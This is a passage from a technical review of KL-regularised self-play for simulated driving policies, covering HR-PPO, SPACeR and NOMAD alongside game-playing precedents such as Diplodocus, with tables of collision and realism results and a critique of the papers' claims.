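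A moderate amount of search made the program stronger and better at predicting human moves. In chess, a policy cloned from players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves by itself and 54.3% with search. When the search gave the cloned policy's predictions too little weight, accuracy fell to 52.4%. In Go, search raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, the program won more than 90% of games against the cloned policy alone and still predicted human moves more accurately.

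These gains in accuracy are small, but they show that the policy closest to the anchor isn't necessarily the most human-like. Good players plan ahead, and a cloned network that chooses moves without looking ahead misses some of that planning. Drivers plan ahead too, so some pressure from reward could make a cloned driving policy more human-like as well as safer. If so, realism should be highest at a moderate penalty weight. But NOMAD's realism kept rising with the weight over the range its researchers tried, although their reward covers very little of what drivers care about.

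Diplomacy needs a different method because all seven players move at once. Jacob and colleagues developed an algorithm called piKL-hedge, in which each player maximises expected reward minus λ KL(π, ref), the reverse direction. The algorithm repeatedly simulates the current turn, keeps track of the average reward Q(a) of each action and sets

π(a) ∝ exp { [Q(a) + λ ln ref(a)] / (κ + λ) }

The number κ makes early choices more random and shrinks towards zero as the simulation continues. When it reaches zero, the formula becomes ref(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), which is the reverse-KL optimum for the single decision above, with estimated rewards in place of known ones. The resulting agent predicted human moves as accurately as the cloned policy and played much better.

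*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* extended this to reinforcement learning. It also replaced the single weight with a range of weights, to represent players who stick to human habits more or less closely. The agent, called Diplodocus, plans as though the other players may have high weights but plays with a low weight itself, so it expects human-like behaviour from others and looks for a good response without imitating people as closely. The paper also found that an agent that merely started self-play from a cloned policy still drifted away from human conventions.

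The driving methods haven't adopted this separation. In regularised self-play, every car has the same weight, so a policy with a small penalty trains among cars that are no more human-like than it is. Cornelisse and colleagues' simulator can pass the weight to the policy as an input, which would allow a mix of drivers in one scene, but they kept the weight fixed.

The Diplomacy researchers also tested their agents in 200 games, each with one agent and six anonymous humans. Two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games. This is direct evidence that a KL penalty can help an agent coordinate with humans. There is no comparable test for the driving policies.

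### Which guarantees carry over to driving

The algorithm behind Diplodocus has been proven to have no regret. As the number of simulated rounds grows, a player's average reward minus the KL penalty becomes at least as good as it would have been with the best single fixed policy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average policies also approach an equilibrium of the game with this penalty included.

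Very little of this applies to the driving methods. The equilibrium result is for two opponents, while driving involves many people whose interests partly agree. The result doesn't cover seven-player Diplomacy either, where the support comes from experiments. The proof also concerns an algorithm that repeatedly works through a small set of actions for one turn, with reverse KL, whereas HR-PPO, spiced self-play and NOMAD train a neural network with PPO and forward KL. Even where the proof applies, it doesn't show that the equilibrium will be the one people use.

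A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows the true reward for driving. In Diplomacy, the rules determine the score, so the penalty only has to steer the agent towards human ways of pursuing it. The driving reward leaves out courtesy and much else. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that they rely on imitation to supply what is missing, and that it isn't clear whether the KL penalty can.

The reverse-KL formula suggests that it can do so partly. Suppose people choose actions in proportion to exp(h(a)/c), where h(a) is everything they care about and c is how randomly they choose. Let h(a) = r(a) + m(a), where r(a) is the reward the developer wrote down and m(a) is what is missing, such as courtesy. If the reference models people perfectly, the best policy for a single decision is

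π(a) ∝ exp { m(a)/c + r(a) (1/c + 1/β) }

The missing part still influences the policy through the reference. But the written reward affects the policy twice, once through the reference and once directly. Relative to the written reward, courtesy therefore has only β/(β + c) of the weight it has for people. This fraction is one half if β equals c, and about 9% if β is a tenth of c.

A larger weight brings the policy closer to the human balance, but it also makes the policy copy more of the real anchor's mistakes, which this calculation leaves out. A more complete reward would leave less for the anchor to supply, but it would take more work to design.

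## Self-play held close to half an hour of human driving

Two experiments tested whether a forward-KL penalty, anchored to half an hour of human driving, makes self-play cars safer among human traffic. The first, HR-PPO (2024), used only 200 training scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues returned to the idea in 2026 with up to 50,000 scenes and about 140 times as many training steps. In both experiments, the penalty sharply reduced collisions with replayed traffic. The second experiment's absolute results are far better, but only part of that improvement is due to the human data, because the reward, the simulator and the number of scenes also changed.

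### HR-PPO on 200 scenes

Cornelisse and Vinitsky drew 10,200 scenes at random from the Waymo recordings, trained on 200 of them and kept 10,000 for testing. Scenes averaged about 12 vehicles, and during training copies of the policy drove all of them. Each car's view extended up to 80 metres ahead and to the sides, and it had eight seconds to reach its goal. The only reward was +1 for reaching the goal. Training ran for 140 million steps, which took five days on one GPU, and the policies were still improving when it ended.

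The paper's abstract reports a 93% success rate and a 3% collision rate, measured on the 200 training scenes with a copy of the policy driving every car. A harder test puts the policy in one randomly chosen vehicle among replayed traffic in an unseen scene. The table shows the results of this test, along with the collision rates for the same test on the training scenes.

| Policy | Reached goal, test scenes | Collided, test scenes | Collided, training scenes |
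|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning (the anchor) | 44.0% | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| PPO | 67.4% | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| HR-PPO | 76.3% | 14.65% | 10.1% |

On the test scenes, the penalty nearly halved PPO's collision rate and got more cars to their goals. HR-PPO collides less than the policy trained by behavioural cloning on the training scenes, but not on the test scenes. The Cornelisse and Vinitsky project page describes HR-PPO as better than both alternatives on both sets, which is true of reaching goals but not of avoiding collisions. Even on the training scenes, HR-PPO had no advantage in collisions when each policy drove the recording car. The cloned policy collided in 6.0% of the 200 scenes and HR-PPO in 8.5%, although a difference that small could easily be chance.

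The collision rate makes the cloned policy look better than it is, though, because the policy leaves the road in 19% of the test cases, and a car that has left the road can no longer hit anyone. Dividing collisions by arrivals gives 33 collisions for every 100 cloned cars that reach their goals, compared with 19 for HR-PPO and 41 for PPO. HR-PPO is clearly the best of the three by this measure, which matters because simulated cars need to reach their goals.

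The penalty has no clear benefit when copies of the policy drive all the cars. HR-PPO's collision rate on the test scenes was 6.4%, compared with 8.9% for PPO, but that difference may be due to chance in a particular training run. The researchers also trained each method ten times on 50 scenes and tested it, apparently in self-play. Collision rates averaged 3.3% for PPO and 5.0% for HR-PPO, with individual HR-PPO runs ranging from 3.5% to 7.9%. The difference between the methods among replayed drivers was more than 12 percentage points, much larger than that spread, so it is stronger evidence for the penalty.

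### Crossing paths

Cornelisse and Vinitsky counted how often each recorded vehicle's path crossed another's within five seconds. In the training scenes, 73% of the paths had no such crossing, so an average over all cars mostly reflects driving that needs little coordination.

When a vehicle's path crossed at least one other, PPO collided with replayed traffic in 40–65% of cases, and the rate rose with the number of crossings. HR-PPO's collision rate with replayed traffic stayed within about 5 to 8 percentage points of its rate among copies of itself, however many paths crossed. This is the paper's best evidence that the penalty helps with coordination in particular, but it comes from the training scenes, and the paper doesn't report the same breakdown for unseen scenes.

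Failures to give way can't explain all of PPO's collisions. If the 27% of vehicles with crossing paths collided at those rates, they would account for 11 to 18 percentage points of PPO's overall 24.2%. The rest must come from cars whose recorded drivers crossed nobody's path, which means roughly 9% to 18% of those cars crashed. Weaving may have caused some of these crashes, since one of the project's videos shows a PPO car zigzagging along a motorway where the HR-PPO car stays in its lane. After watching 50 random scenes, the researchers concluded that HR-PPO's style fits the recorded traffic better and that it leaves more room around other vehicles. The extra room would reduce collisions even if HR-PPO were no better at anticipating what people do.

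### Why HR-PPO cars still failed

Cornelisse and Vinitsky examined 100 training scenes and 100 test scenes in replayed traffic. HR-PPO failed in 6% of the training scenes and 21% of the test scenes, and the researchers sorted the failures by cause:

- About 35% were collisions in which the car failed to anticipate a recorded driver.
- About 35% came from errors in the data or the set-up, such as goals that no car could reach.
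- About 25% were cars that left the road on sharp turns or on the way to awkwardly placed goals.

They conclude that around 60% of the failures have more to do with the data or difficult routes than with coordination. That may be right, but the sample has only 27 failures, so each percentage is based on seven to ten cases. It is also debatable whether a sharp turn excuses a failure, because a person drove the same route successfully. But the simulator's coarse steering grid made some turns hard to reproduce, even with the actions inferred from the recordings.

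The cloned policy failed so often for basic reasons that its results don't show whether it also had coordination problems. It is therefore unclear whether HR-PPO learned to coordinate from the cloned policy it was anchored to or from self-play.

### From 140 million steps to 20 billion

HR-PPO's training averaged about 320 steps a second. By 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues could train for 20 billion steps in 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card, or about 370,000 steps a second. Each step is a tenth of a second, so 20 billion steps amount to 63 years of driving.

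They kept HR-PPO's basic method but added penalties for collisions and leaving the road, made the actions finer, gave the policy a memory and trained on up to 50,000 scenes. Because of these changes, the two papers' collision rates can't be compared directly, but each paper has its own unregularised policy as a baseline.

In training, the policy controls every moving road user in a scene, including pedestrians and cyclists. *SPACeR* replays recorded pedestrians and cyclists instead, which adds a second source of human behaviour to the training. Cornelisse and colleagues avoided this so that they could count exactly how much human driving they had used. But their anchor learned only from a car, so the penalty presumably pulls simulated pedestrians towards moving like cars.

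### How much human driving is enough

The researchers trained policies with anchors fitted to between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving. They tested each policy in 10,000 unseen scenes, where it drove the recording car among replayed traffic. They also trained SMART, the traffic model that learns only from recordings, on the same amounts of data. For SMART's largest amount, 52 days, they used a published model fine-tuned in closed loop.

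| Human driving used | Self-play, all collisions | Self-play, at fault | SMART, all collisions | SMART, at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | – | – |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 32.0% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 17.9% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 11.4% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| 52 days | – | – | 4.4% | 1.6% |

Half an hour of human data cuts the at-fault rate to a third of what it is without any. More data then makes no visible difference to that rate, given the margins of 0.2 to 0.3 points that the paper reports for the last three self-play figures. The overall collision rate keeps falling, from 2.0% to 1.4%, so the extra data may still help.

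SMART's at-fault rate roughly halves with each row, but each halving takes a larger multiple of data than the one before. The researchers used a smaller network for the versions they trained themselves, so the last row benefits from a larger network as well as more data. Even so, half an hour of recordings seems unlikely ever to produce a usable driver by imitation alone.

The comparison between collision rates of 0.7% for regularised self-play and 1.6% for SMART needs two adjustments, one of them for time at risk. Self-play cars disappear when they reach their goals, after an average of 6.4 seconds with the penalty and 3.8 seconds without it. SMART has no goal and presumably drives for the full eight seconds it has to predict. On those assumptions, the regularised car causes a collision about once every 15 minutes of driving, SMART once every eight minutes and the unregularised car once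 every three. The adjustment slightly reduces the regularised car's lead over SMART and increases its lead over the unregularised car. Ordinary drivers crash far less often than any of the three, but they don't share the road with cars that never react to them.

Unlike SMART, which only imitates, regularised self-play has a reward and a goal, and it practises among copies of itself. The experiment supports this combined method over pure imitation, but it can't show which difference matters most because it changes them all at once. The comparison with unregularised self-play isolates the effect of the penalty, because nothing else differs.

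Luck in training could still affect these results, because the paper lists a single random seed and reports its best trained policies. Its error margins therefore mostly reflect variation between test scenes rather than between training runs. The drop from 2.1% to 0.7% is probably too large to be luck, and a separate count of individual collisions shows a similar drop, from 213 at-fault collisions for the unregularised policy to 62 for the regularised one. Differences of a few tenths of a point between anchors could be luck.

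### The number of training scenes matters more

The researchers also varied the number of recorded scenes from 10 to 50,000 while keeping the anchors fixed. These scenes supplied the road layouts, starting positions and goals. With the 30-minute anchor, the at-fault rate in replayed traffic fell from 14% with 10 scenes to 0.7% with 50,000.

The paper gives the fullest results for 200 especially interactive test scenes. The table shows at-fault collision rates in replayed traffic.

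| Training scenes | No anchor | 30-minute anchor | 3-hour anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Going from 10 to 10,000 scenes cuts the unregularised policy's rate by a factor of eleven. Adding the 30-minute anchor at 10,000 scenes cuts it by a further factor of 1.7. The anchor helps in every row, which makes its effect more believable, but most of the reduction comes from variety in the training scenes. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 scenes gives no clear further gain in this test.

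The three-hour anchor helps less than the half-hour anchor in every row, even though it drives better and its data comes from 1,200 scenes rather than 200. This is puzzling because an anchor's benefit with few scenes could come from its data covering roads that a policy practising on 10 scenes has never driven, and the three-hour anchor's data covers more of them. Variation between training runs may explain the result, and repeated runs would show whether it does.

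These results also help explain HR-PPO's weaker figures. It trained on only 200 scenes, and at that scale adding more helps a great deal. Cornelisse and Vinitsky correctly predicted in 2024 that more scenes would close much of the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar roads.

The 2026 paper's appendix puts the unregularised policy's at-fault rate with 50,000 scenes at 0.5–1%, but its main results give 2.1%. The higher figure is more likely because the same appendix passage reports that the policy's at-fault rate is 1.5 points higher in replayed traffic than in self-play, which is impossible if the replay figure is below 1.5%.

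### Practising against recordings instead

Both projects tried training one car while everyone else in the scene replayed their recorded movements. If the aim is to drive well among people, practising against recorded people might seem better than practising against copies of itself.

In 2024, HR-PPO trained this way collided in 11.35% of the replay tests on unseen scenes, compared with 14.65% for the self-play version, and reached 72.7% of goals, compared with 76.3%. Cornelisse and Vinitsky present self-play as the better method, but in these tests it was better only at reaching goals. When copies of the policy drove all the cars, the self-play version was better on both measures, with a collision rate of 6.4% compared with 10.3% and a goal rate of 86.7% compared with 76.5%.

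The 2026 results follow the same pattern. Policies trained against recordings had a lower at-fault rate in replayed traffic than any self-play policy in the paper, but their rate was about four times as high among copies of themselves. Cornelisse and colleagues take the second result as a sign that training with partners who react makes a policy more robust. That is reasonable, since a policy trained in replayed traffic has never encountered drivers who respond to it. But each kind of policy does best in the kind of traffic it trained in, so neither test is neutral. Rule-based traffic would be a fairer test, and the paper doesn't report how the replay-trained policies do there.

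The strongest argument for self-play here is probably that it needs less data. Practising against recordings requires full tracks of all the surrounding traffic in every training scene, which defeats the purpose of using only half an hour of human driving.

Self-play doesn't always beat training a single car, either. *DriveZero* (2026) compared the two in a simulator with several kinds of traffic. In self-play, the same policy drove the main car and up to ten others, alongside cars that followed simple rules. Average scores over six closed-loop evaluations were about the same, although the self-play versions had trained for twice as many updates. Varied traffic may therefore be a good substitute for copies of the policy that improve over time.

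### What practice adds to the anchor

Half an hour of human driving provides about 18,000 recorded steps, while self-play provides 20 billion. The policy trained with self-play drives far better than its anchor, and Cornelisse and colleagues suggest two reasons why self-play helps so much.

Self-play covers far more situations than any recording. The cars start out driving almost at random, so they get into trouble that recorded drivers rarely got into, and they can learn from the reward how to get out of it.

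The other cars also change during self-play training, from erratic to competent, so a policy has to cope with a series of different drivers. A car trained on recordings always meets the same traffic, however it behaves. As evidence, the paper contrasts SMART's 6% collision rate among its own copies with its 1.6% among replayed drivers. But the 6% includes all collisions, while the 1.6% includes only at-fault ones. Counting all collisions in both settings gives 6.1% and 4.4%, a much smaller difference.

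Self-play against copies provides limited variety because all the cars share one policy at any moment in training, and by the end they all drive competently in much the same way. Distelzweig and colleagues found that even very long self-play without human data left policies poorly prepared for rule-based traffic. A richer reward, with terms for comfort and keeping to the lane, widened the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar traffic. The penalty makes all the copies more human-like, so the policy both drives more like a person and practises with better stand-ins for people. No experiment has separated these two effects. One way to do so would be to apply the penalty only to the surrounding cars, and then only to the car being tested.

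### What the 2,500-fold saving leaves out

The paper's headline claim is that its method needs 2,500 times less human driving than comparable imitation learning. That figure compares 30 minutes of driving, from 200 nine-second scenes, with 75,000 minutes from the 500,000 scenes in the full Waymo training set.

The claim may understate the difference in data, because it counts one driver per scene, while the published SMART model learned from all the road users in each scene. The researchers estimate an average of five road users per scene, which gives SMART 225 million recorded steps, 12,500 times the anchor's 18,000.

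But the self-play stage also uses recorded scenes, which the claim doesn't count. It uses 50,000 scenes, or 125 hours of recording, which is a tenth of the scenes in the full training set. If 10,000 scenes are enough, as the interactive tests suggest, the share falls to a fiftieth. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that road layouts and starting positions cost much less to collect than human driving. That seems fair, since a company can survey roads once and a starting position needs only a single moment of observation.

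Goals are more of a problem. A car's goal is its last recorded position, so finding it requires tracking the car until it leaves view or the scene ends. The goal also reveals part of what the driver did. Suppose a driver stopped to let others pass and was still waiting when the recording ended. The goal then lies on the near side of the junction, and the simulated car never has to decide whether to go. The policy receives this information in both training and testing. A real car's navigation system would supply its route, but not where a human driver would be nine seconds later.

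Self-play doesn't need recorded starts and goals. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* placed cars at random on a map of Tartu and generated waypoints from its lane network. Combining that approach with a human anchor would show how much the 2026 results depend on recorded goals. Until someone tries this, we can say only that the method needs very few examples of human actions but has so far also used many recorded scenes.

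The half hour is also unusually eventful and varied, because it consists of 200 short clips from recordings that Waymo chose for their interactions. The paper describes its approach as replacing reward design with about an hour of data collection, but an hour of ordinary driving would be mostly uneventful and cover only a few roads. A developer without such a dataset would have to record much more and pick out the useful moments, or accept less varied data. Nobody has tested whether half an hour of continuous driving works as well.

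### The 200 hardest scenes

To find harder tests, Cornelisse and colleagues ranked 10,000 unseen scenes by how often other road users' paths crossed that of the recording car. They kept the top 200 and ran each policy ten times in each scene. Policies trained on 50,000 scenes with anchors of at least half an hour of human driving had at-fault rates of 2.1–2.8% in replayed traffic, compared with 0.6–0.8% in ordinary scenes.

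The paper states that regularised self-play keeps the same margin over its rivals in these scenes. Its figures support this for unregularised self-play, which has an at-fault collision rate of 4.9%, but not for SMART. The SMART model trained on 52 days of driving has an at-fault rate of 2.7%, practically the same as the 2.6% for self-play regularised with half an hour of driving. SMART does slightly better when all collisions are counted, at 5.4% compared with 6.0%. Self-play with the 30-hour anchor has lower rates than SMART on both measures, at 2.1% for at-fault collisions and 4.2% for all collisions, although the at-fault difference could be due to chance.

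Regularised self-play completes far more of these scenes than SMART, 93% compared with 43%, though much of that difference must come from SMART not being given a destination. Matching a model trained on 52 days of recordings is impressive for a policy with half an hour of human examples, but the policy's clear safety advantage in ordinary scenes disappears where coordination matters most.

However, the number of crossing paths may not be the best measure of difficulty. If the 200 scenes come from the same 10,000 as the main test, a rate of 2.6% means they contain about five of the more than 60 at-fault collisions in the whole set. Most of the collisions would then happen in scenes ranked as easier. Some may involve a replayed car that cuts in or a stationary obstacle, neither of which requires many crossing paths.

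Cornelisse and colleagues think the training scenes are partly to blame, because they are short and contain few close interactions. Their suggested remedies include training more often on scenes that are difficult for the policy and making some of the other drivers fail to notice its car. Another is to let the anchor drive some of the surrounding cars. This would give the policy more human-like partners without new data, but the anchor fails in at least a third of scenes, so those partners would also crash often.

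### Adding the penalty to a finished policy

In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), an outside group, tried a version of the penalty on a policy that had already finished training, with 100 billion steps of self-play and a detailed reward. They compared ways to improve the policy, giving each method another billion steps. One method continued self-play, and another added a KL penalty towards a policy cloned from their training scenes.

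They tested the results on 1,000 interactive and 1,000 random Waymo scenes, with eight kinds of surrounding traffic. A car scores zero if it misses its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision, and otherwise earns up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. On the interactive scenes, both methods averaged 58.7. On the random scenes, the penalty gave 69.9, compared with 68.2 for continued self-play. The averages conceal large differences between types of traffic:

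| Scenes and traffic | Continued self-play | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive, rule-based | 50.9 | 44.9 |
| Interactive, replayed | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Random, rule-based | 65.3 | 69.3 |
| Random, replayed | 66.1 | 62.7 |

The penalty lowers the score among rule-based cars in interactive scenes and raises it in random ones, and does the opposite among replayed cars. This pattern has no obvious explanation. The penalty also might not address the policy's main weakness. The policy ran out of time in 23% of the interactive scenes, often because it kept waiting, whereas the cars in Cornelisse and colleagues' experiment rushed.

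This does not replicate the 2026 experiment, in which the penalty shaped the policy from the start and the reward was minimal. The score also has no term for similarity to human driving, so it might not reflect the change the penalty is meant to produce. Still, the result suggests that a developer who already has a cautious policy with a carefully designed reward shouldn't expect the large safety gain Cornelisse and colleagues found.

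## Larger reference models and transfer to new cities

Half an hour of human driving is enough to train a useful anchor, but a traffic model fitted to the whole Waymo training set imitates people much better. Researchers at Berkeley and the autonomous-vehicle software company Applied Intuition tested such a model as an anchor in *SPACeR* (ICLR 2026). Wang and colleagues tested an anchor that is limited in a different way, because it comes from a city where people drive on the other side of the road.

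### Realism and speed

*SPACeR* trains a policy of about 65,000 parameters for one billion steps on 10,000 Waymo scenes, which takes one to two days on a single data-centre GPU. It compares this policy with PPO without an anchor, HR-PPO with a small cloned anchor, and the imitation models SMART and CAT-K. CAT-K is a fine-tuned version of SMART and serves as SPACeR's anchor. Each method controls all the cars in a scene, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements.

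| | PPO | HR-PPO | SPACeR | SMART | CAT-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism score | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.741 | 0.720 | 0.766 |
| Speed and acceleration part | 0.327 | 0.341 | 0.411 | 0.450 | 0.490 |
| Interaction part | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.779 | 0.725 | 0.792 |
| Map part | 0.875 | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.870 | 0.890 |
| minADE | 12.7 m | 12.3 m | 4.1 m | 1.8 m | 1.5 m |
| Collisions | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 17% | 6% |
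| Scenes simulated per second | 212 | 212 | 212 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

The traffic-model anchor closes a little over half of the realism gap between PPO and CAT-K. Most of the gain comes from more human-like speeds and acceleration. The cars are not measurably safer, since the difference between 3.6% and 3.8% is smaller than the variation the paper reports for either figure. But they collide less than the anchor does, so training with a reward corrected some of the anchor's mistakes.

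SPACeR simulates traffic about nine times as fast as the imitation models. One GPU simulates 212 eight-second scenes a second, which amounts to 28 minutes of traffic. The speed comes from the small network. The anchor adds realism without slowing the finished policy, which runs as fast as one trained by PPO without an anchor.

Videos on the *SPACeR* project page suggest how the higher-scoring cars drive differently. The PPO and HR-PPO cars often stop and start, while the SPACeR cars drive more smoothly. At one junction, an HR-PPO car gives way abruptly, just before a collision, while a SPACeR car slows down well in advance. The researchers chose these clips, so the videos don't show how common such differences are.

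### Pedestrians and cyclists

In a separate experiment, the researchers let the policy control all road users, including pedestrians and cyclists. They gave each type of road user its own vocabulary of short movements and its own output layer in the network. For pedestrians and cyclists alone, the realism score was 0.648 with PPO, 0.668 with HR-PPO and 0.729 with SPACeR. minADE fell from 7.7 metres with PPO to 2.1 metres with SPACeR.

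For pedestrians, the gain over PPO is more than twice as large as for cars. One plausible reason is that the reward constrains walking even less than driving. A car that stays on the road and avoids collisions is already driving roughly as it should, but a pedestrian can follow the same rules and still wander almost anywhere.

Removing the KL penalty from the full pedestrian method lowered realism to 0.607, below PPO's score. *SPACeR* doesn't explain why. The reward for likely actions may do harm without the penalty, as it seemed to for cars. The realism score also doesn't measure whether pedestrians use pavements and crossings, so a score of 0.729 doesn't mean they cross the road where people would.

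### Driving without a goal reward

Rewarding cars for reaching a goal and then removing them from the scene encourages them to rush. *SPACeR* points out that it also reduces traffic, which makes the rest of the scene easier. If the cars stay, most of them stop at their goals, which looks just as odd. The researchers therefore trained the policy both with and without information about its destination, and then tried removing the goal reward.

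If the reward only penalizes collisions and leaving the road, a car trained without an anchor to human driving does best by staying parked. The anchor penalizes standing still where people would drive on, so the car moves.

Realism was 0.74 without the goal reward and 0.73 with it, and the paper concludes that removing the reward improves realism. But the version without the goal reward also added penalties for collisions and leaving the road, which could account for the difference. The pedestrian experiment is a cleaner comparison because it changes only the goal reward, and realism there was 0.728 without the reward and 0.729 with it. Simulated traffic therefore seems not to need a goal reward, but there is little evidence that the reward makes it less realistic. A car's own planner still has to reach its passenger's destination, which the anchor has no information about.

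### Testing planners in simulated traffic

The researchers want to use these cars as traffic for testing planners. They tried about 40 planners, including self-play policies with various rewards, planners that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and planners that choose the lowest-cost path from many candidates. Each planner drove one car among replayed traffic, CAT-K cars and SPACeR cars in separate tests, and was graded with the NAVSIM benchmark's combined driving score.

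The planners' replay scores correlated less with their scores among SPACeR cars than with their scores among CAT-K cars. The researchers interpret the lower correlation as a sign that SPACeR cars make a better test, since replayed cars can't react. The *SPACeR* project page gives an example in which the tested car changes lanes. The replayed car and the CAT-K car both drive into it, and the planner scores 0.38. The SPACeR car slows down, and the planner scores 0.70.

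Unlike that example, the low correlation isn't persuasive, because unrealistic reactions could also cause it. SPACeR cars choose a new movement five times a second with no reaction delay, so they may avoid collisions that a person wouldn't. A planner that gets through traffic by forcing other cars to brake could then look safe.

The collision rates are better evidence. When each model drives all the cars, CAT-K cars collide in 6% of cases and SPACeR cars in 3.6%, so the traffic itself probably causes more of the collisions in CAT-K tests.

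Some planners in the experiment could also provide a stronger test. The researchers trained some self-play policies with a small reward for colliding or leaving the road, and ran one path-generating planner without collision avoidance. In good test traffic, these should rank near the bottom, well below cautious planners. *SPACeR* reports how well the three kinds of traffic agree, but not which kind ranks these planners correctly.

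### Do small cloned anchors help?

The HR-PPO result in *SPACeR* seems to contradict Cornelisse and colleagues' half-hour experiment. In *SPACeR*, a small anchor cloned from the full Waymo training set raised realism by only 0.006, while theirs, cloned from half an hour of driving, raised it by 0.045. NOMAD, Wang and colleagues' city-transfer method, is a useful third case because it also uses a small cloned anchor.

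| | HR-PPO in SPACeR | Half-hour anchor | NOMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes used for the anchor | About 500,000 | 200 | 3,200 |
| Training steps | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 billion |
| Penalty weight | 0.01 | 0.075 | 0.08 |
| Actions | 200 short movements | Three binned numbers | Three binned numbers |
| Training starts from | Scratch | Scratch | The anchor |
| Realism without an anchor | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.65–0.70 |
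| Realism with an anchor | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.757–0.770 |

The NOMAD scores come from a different dataset, so only the gains can be compared, and only roughly. Training length is still an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, because NOMAD's anchor helped a great deal within one billion steps, though its policy had the advantage of starting from the anchor and the other two did not.

The penalty weight is the most likely cause. Suppose the anchor waits 90% of the time, and going is better than waiting by a tenth of a standard deviation on PPO's normalised scale. By the forward-KL formula, the best policy waits 60% of the time with a weight of 0.08, but only 9% with 0.01. The HR-PPO policy in SPACeR was therefore barely anchored. The result is good evidence that a very weak penalty does little, but it doesn't show that small anchors are ineffective.

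The action space probably contributes too. SPACeR's 200 movements come from recorded driving, so each short movement is human-like even without an anchor. With these movements, PPO scored 0.327 for speed and acceleration, compared with about 0.22 for Cornelisse and colleagues' unregularised car. This leaves less for an anchor to correct, though the traffic model still raised the score to 0.411.

SPACeR's use of replayed pedestrians and cyclists, which Cornelisse and colleagues avoided, could also make the anchor look less useful. Replay exposes even the cars trained without an anchor to some human behaviour, which could raise the baseline. The cloned anchor's gain was larger, at 0.020, when the SPACeR policy controlled all road users, but that score excludes cars, so it only weakly supports this explanation.

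The gain also varies between versions of the *SPACeR* experiments. In earlier results, which are still on the project page, the cloned anchor raised realism from 0.693 to 0.707 and cut minADE from 15.5 to 6.7 metres. In the final paper, minADE barely changes.

The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to train SPACeR's HR-PPO baseline with a weight of about 0.075 and leave everything else the same, though keeping training stable would probably require an anchor with less extreme probabilities. If realism rose to about 0.74, the weight would explain most of the disagreement. If it stayed near 0.716, the next test would be whether the half-hour policy lost its gain when given SPACeR's 200 movements. It would be even easier to check the effect of training length by scoring the half-hour policy after its first billion steps.

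### NOMAD: practising on a new city's map

Companies usually record human driving in each new city before their cars can operate there. Maps, speed limits and rough traffic densities are much cheaper to obtain. Wang and colleagues designed NOMAD to adapt a policy using only this cheaper information:

1. Clone a policy from 3,200 nine-second scenes in the original city.
2. Generate practice scenes from the new city's map. For each of 3,200 map sections, a program creates eight scenes by placing cars at random along the lanes. It puts each car's goal further along the connected lanes, about nine seconds away at the car's starting speed.
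3. Continue training the cloned policy by self-play in these scenes, with a forward-KL penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the original. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.

The main experiment transfers the policy from Boston to Singapore and tests it in 800 recorded Singapore scenes, where it drives every moving car.

| Policy | Reached goal | Realism score |
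|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 19% | 0.615 |
| Cloned in Boston | 42% | 0.680 |
| Cloned in Singapore | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Self-play in Singapore, no anchor | About 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
| Recorded actions, rounded to the action grid | 88% | 0.806 |

The ranges for NOMAD cover policies saved at different points in training. All of them beat the policy cloned from local driving on both measures, even though none was trained to imitate Singapore drivers.

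Reaching the goal doesn't always mean driving safely, however. The simulator lets a car continue after a collision or after leaving the road, so a car that hits another and still arrives counts as a success. Among all the cars tested, the share that left the road and never arrived fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, the share that collided and never arrived fell from 3.9% to 0.7%, and the share that simply ran out of time fell from 20.5% to 6.5%. Some of the remaining delays come from excessive caution around parked cars. The maps don't mark kerbside parking, so the practice scenes rarely include it.

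NOMAD did use a little information from Singapore traffic. The maps had no speed limits, so Wang and colleagues substituted the highest starting speed recorded in each map section. They also estimated traffic density from recorded scenes. Neither shows how anyone drove through a junction, and a company could get both from other sources. Moderate errors in the density estimate made almost no difference to the results.

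A more serious limitation is that the practice scenes contain few vehicles. Half have four or fewer, and the typical distance from a vehicle to its nearest neighbour is 124 metres, compared with 27 metres in the recorded scenes. The cars therefore got plenty of practice at following Singapore's roads but much less at dealing with other drivers.

### How a car from Boston learns to keep left

In one test scene in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, two cars driven by the Boston clone approach each other. Both drift right, towards the opposing lane, and collide head-on after 3.3 seconds. With NOMAD, both keep left and pass each other safely.

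Wang and colleagues credit the change to practice on the local map. Avoiding collisions alone can't explain it, because self-play can settle on either side, as it did in Lerer and Peysakhovich's grid game. The details of the method suggest why this practice works. The scenes start cars in Singapore's left-hand lanes, facing the correct way, with goals further along those lanes. A car that moved to the right would face oncoming traffic and then have to cross back to reach its goal. So the cars can learn the convention from the map, without demonstrations from Singapore drivers.

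The Boston anchor constrains the policy only weakly, because forward KL allows a policy to make rare actions common if they earn enough reward. Suppose the anchor drifts right 80% of the time and stays in its lane 20% of the time, and staying is better by half a standard deviation. With a penalty weight of 0.08, the best policy stays in its lane 88% of the time. Much of what the anchor learned in Boston, such as how gently to brake, is useful on either side of the road and does not conflict with the reward.

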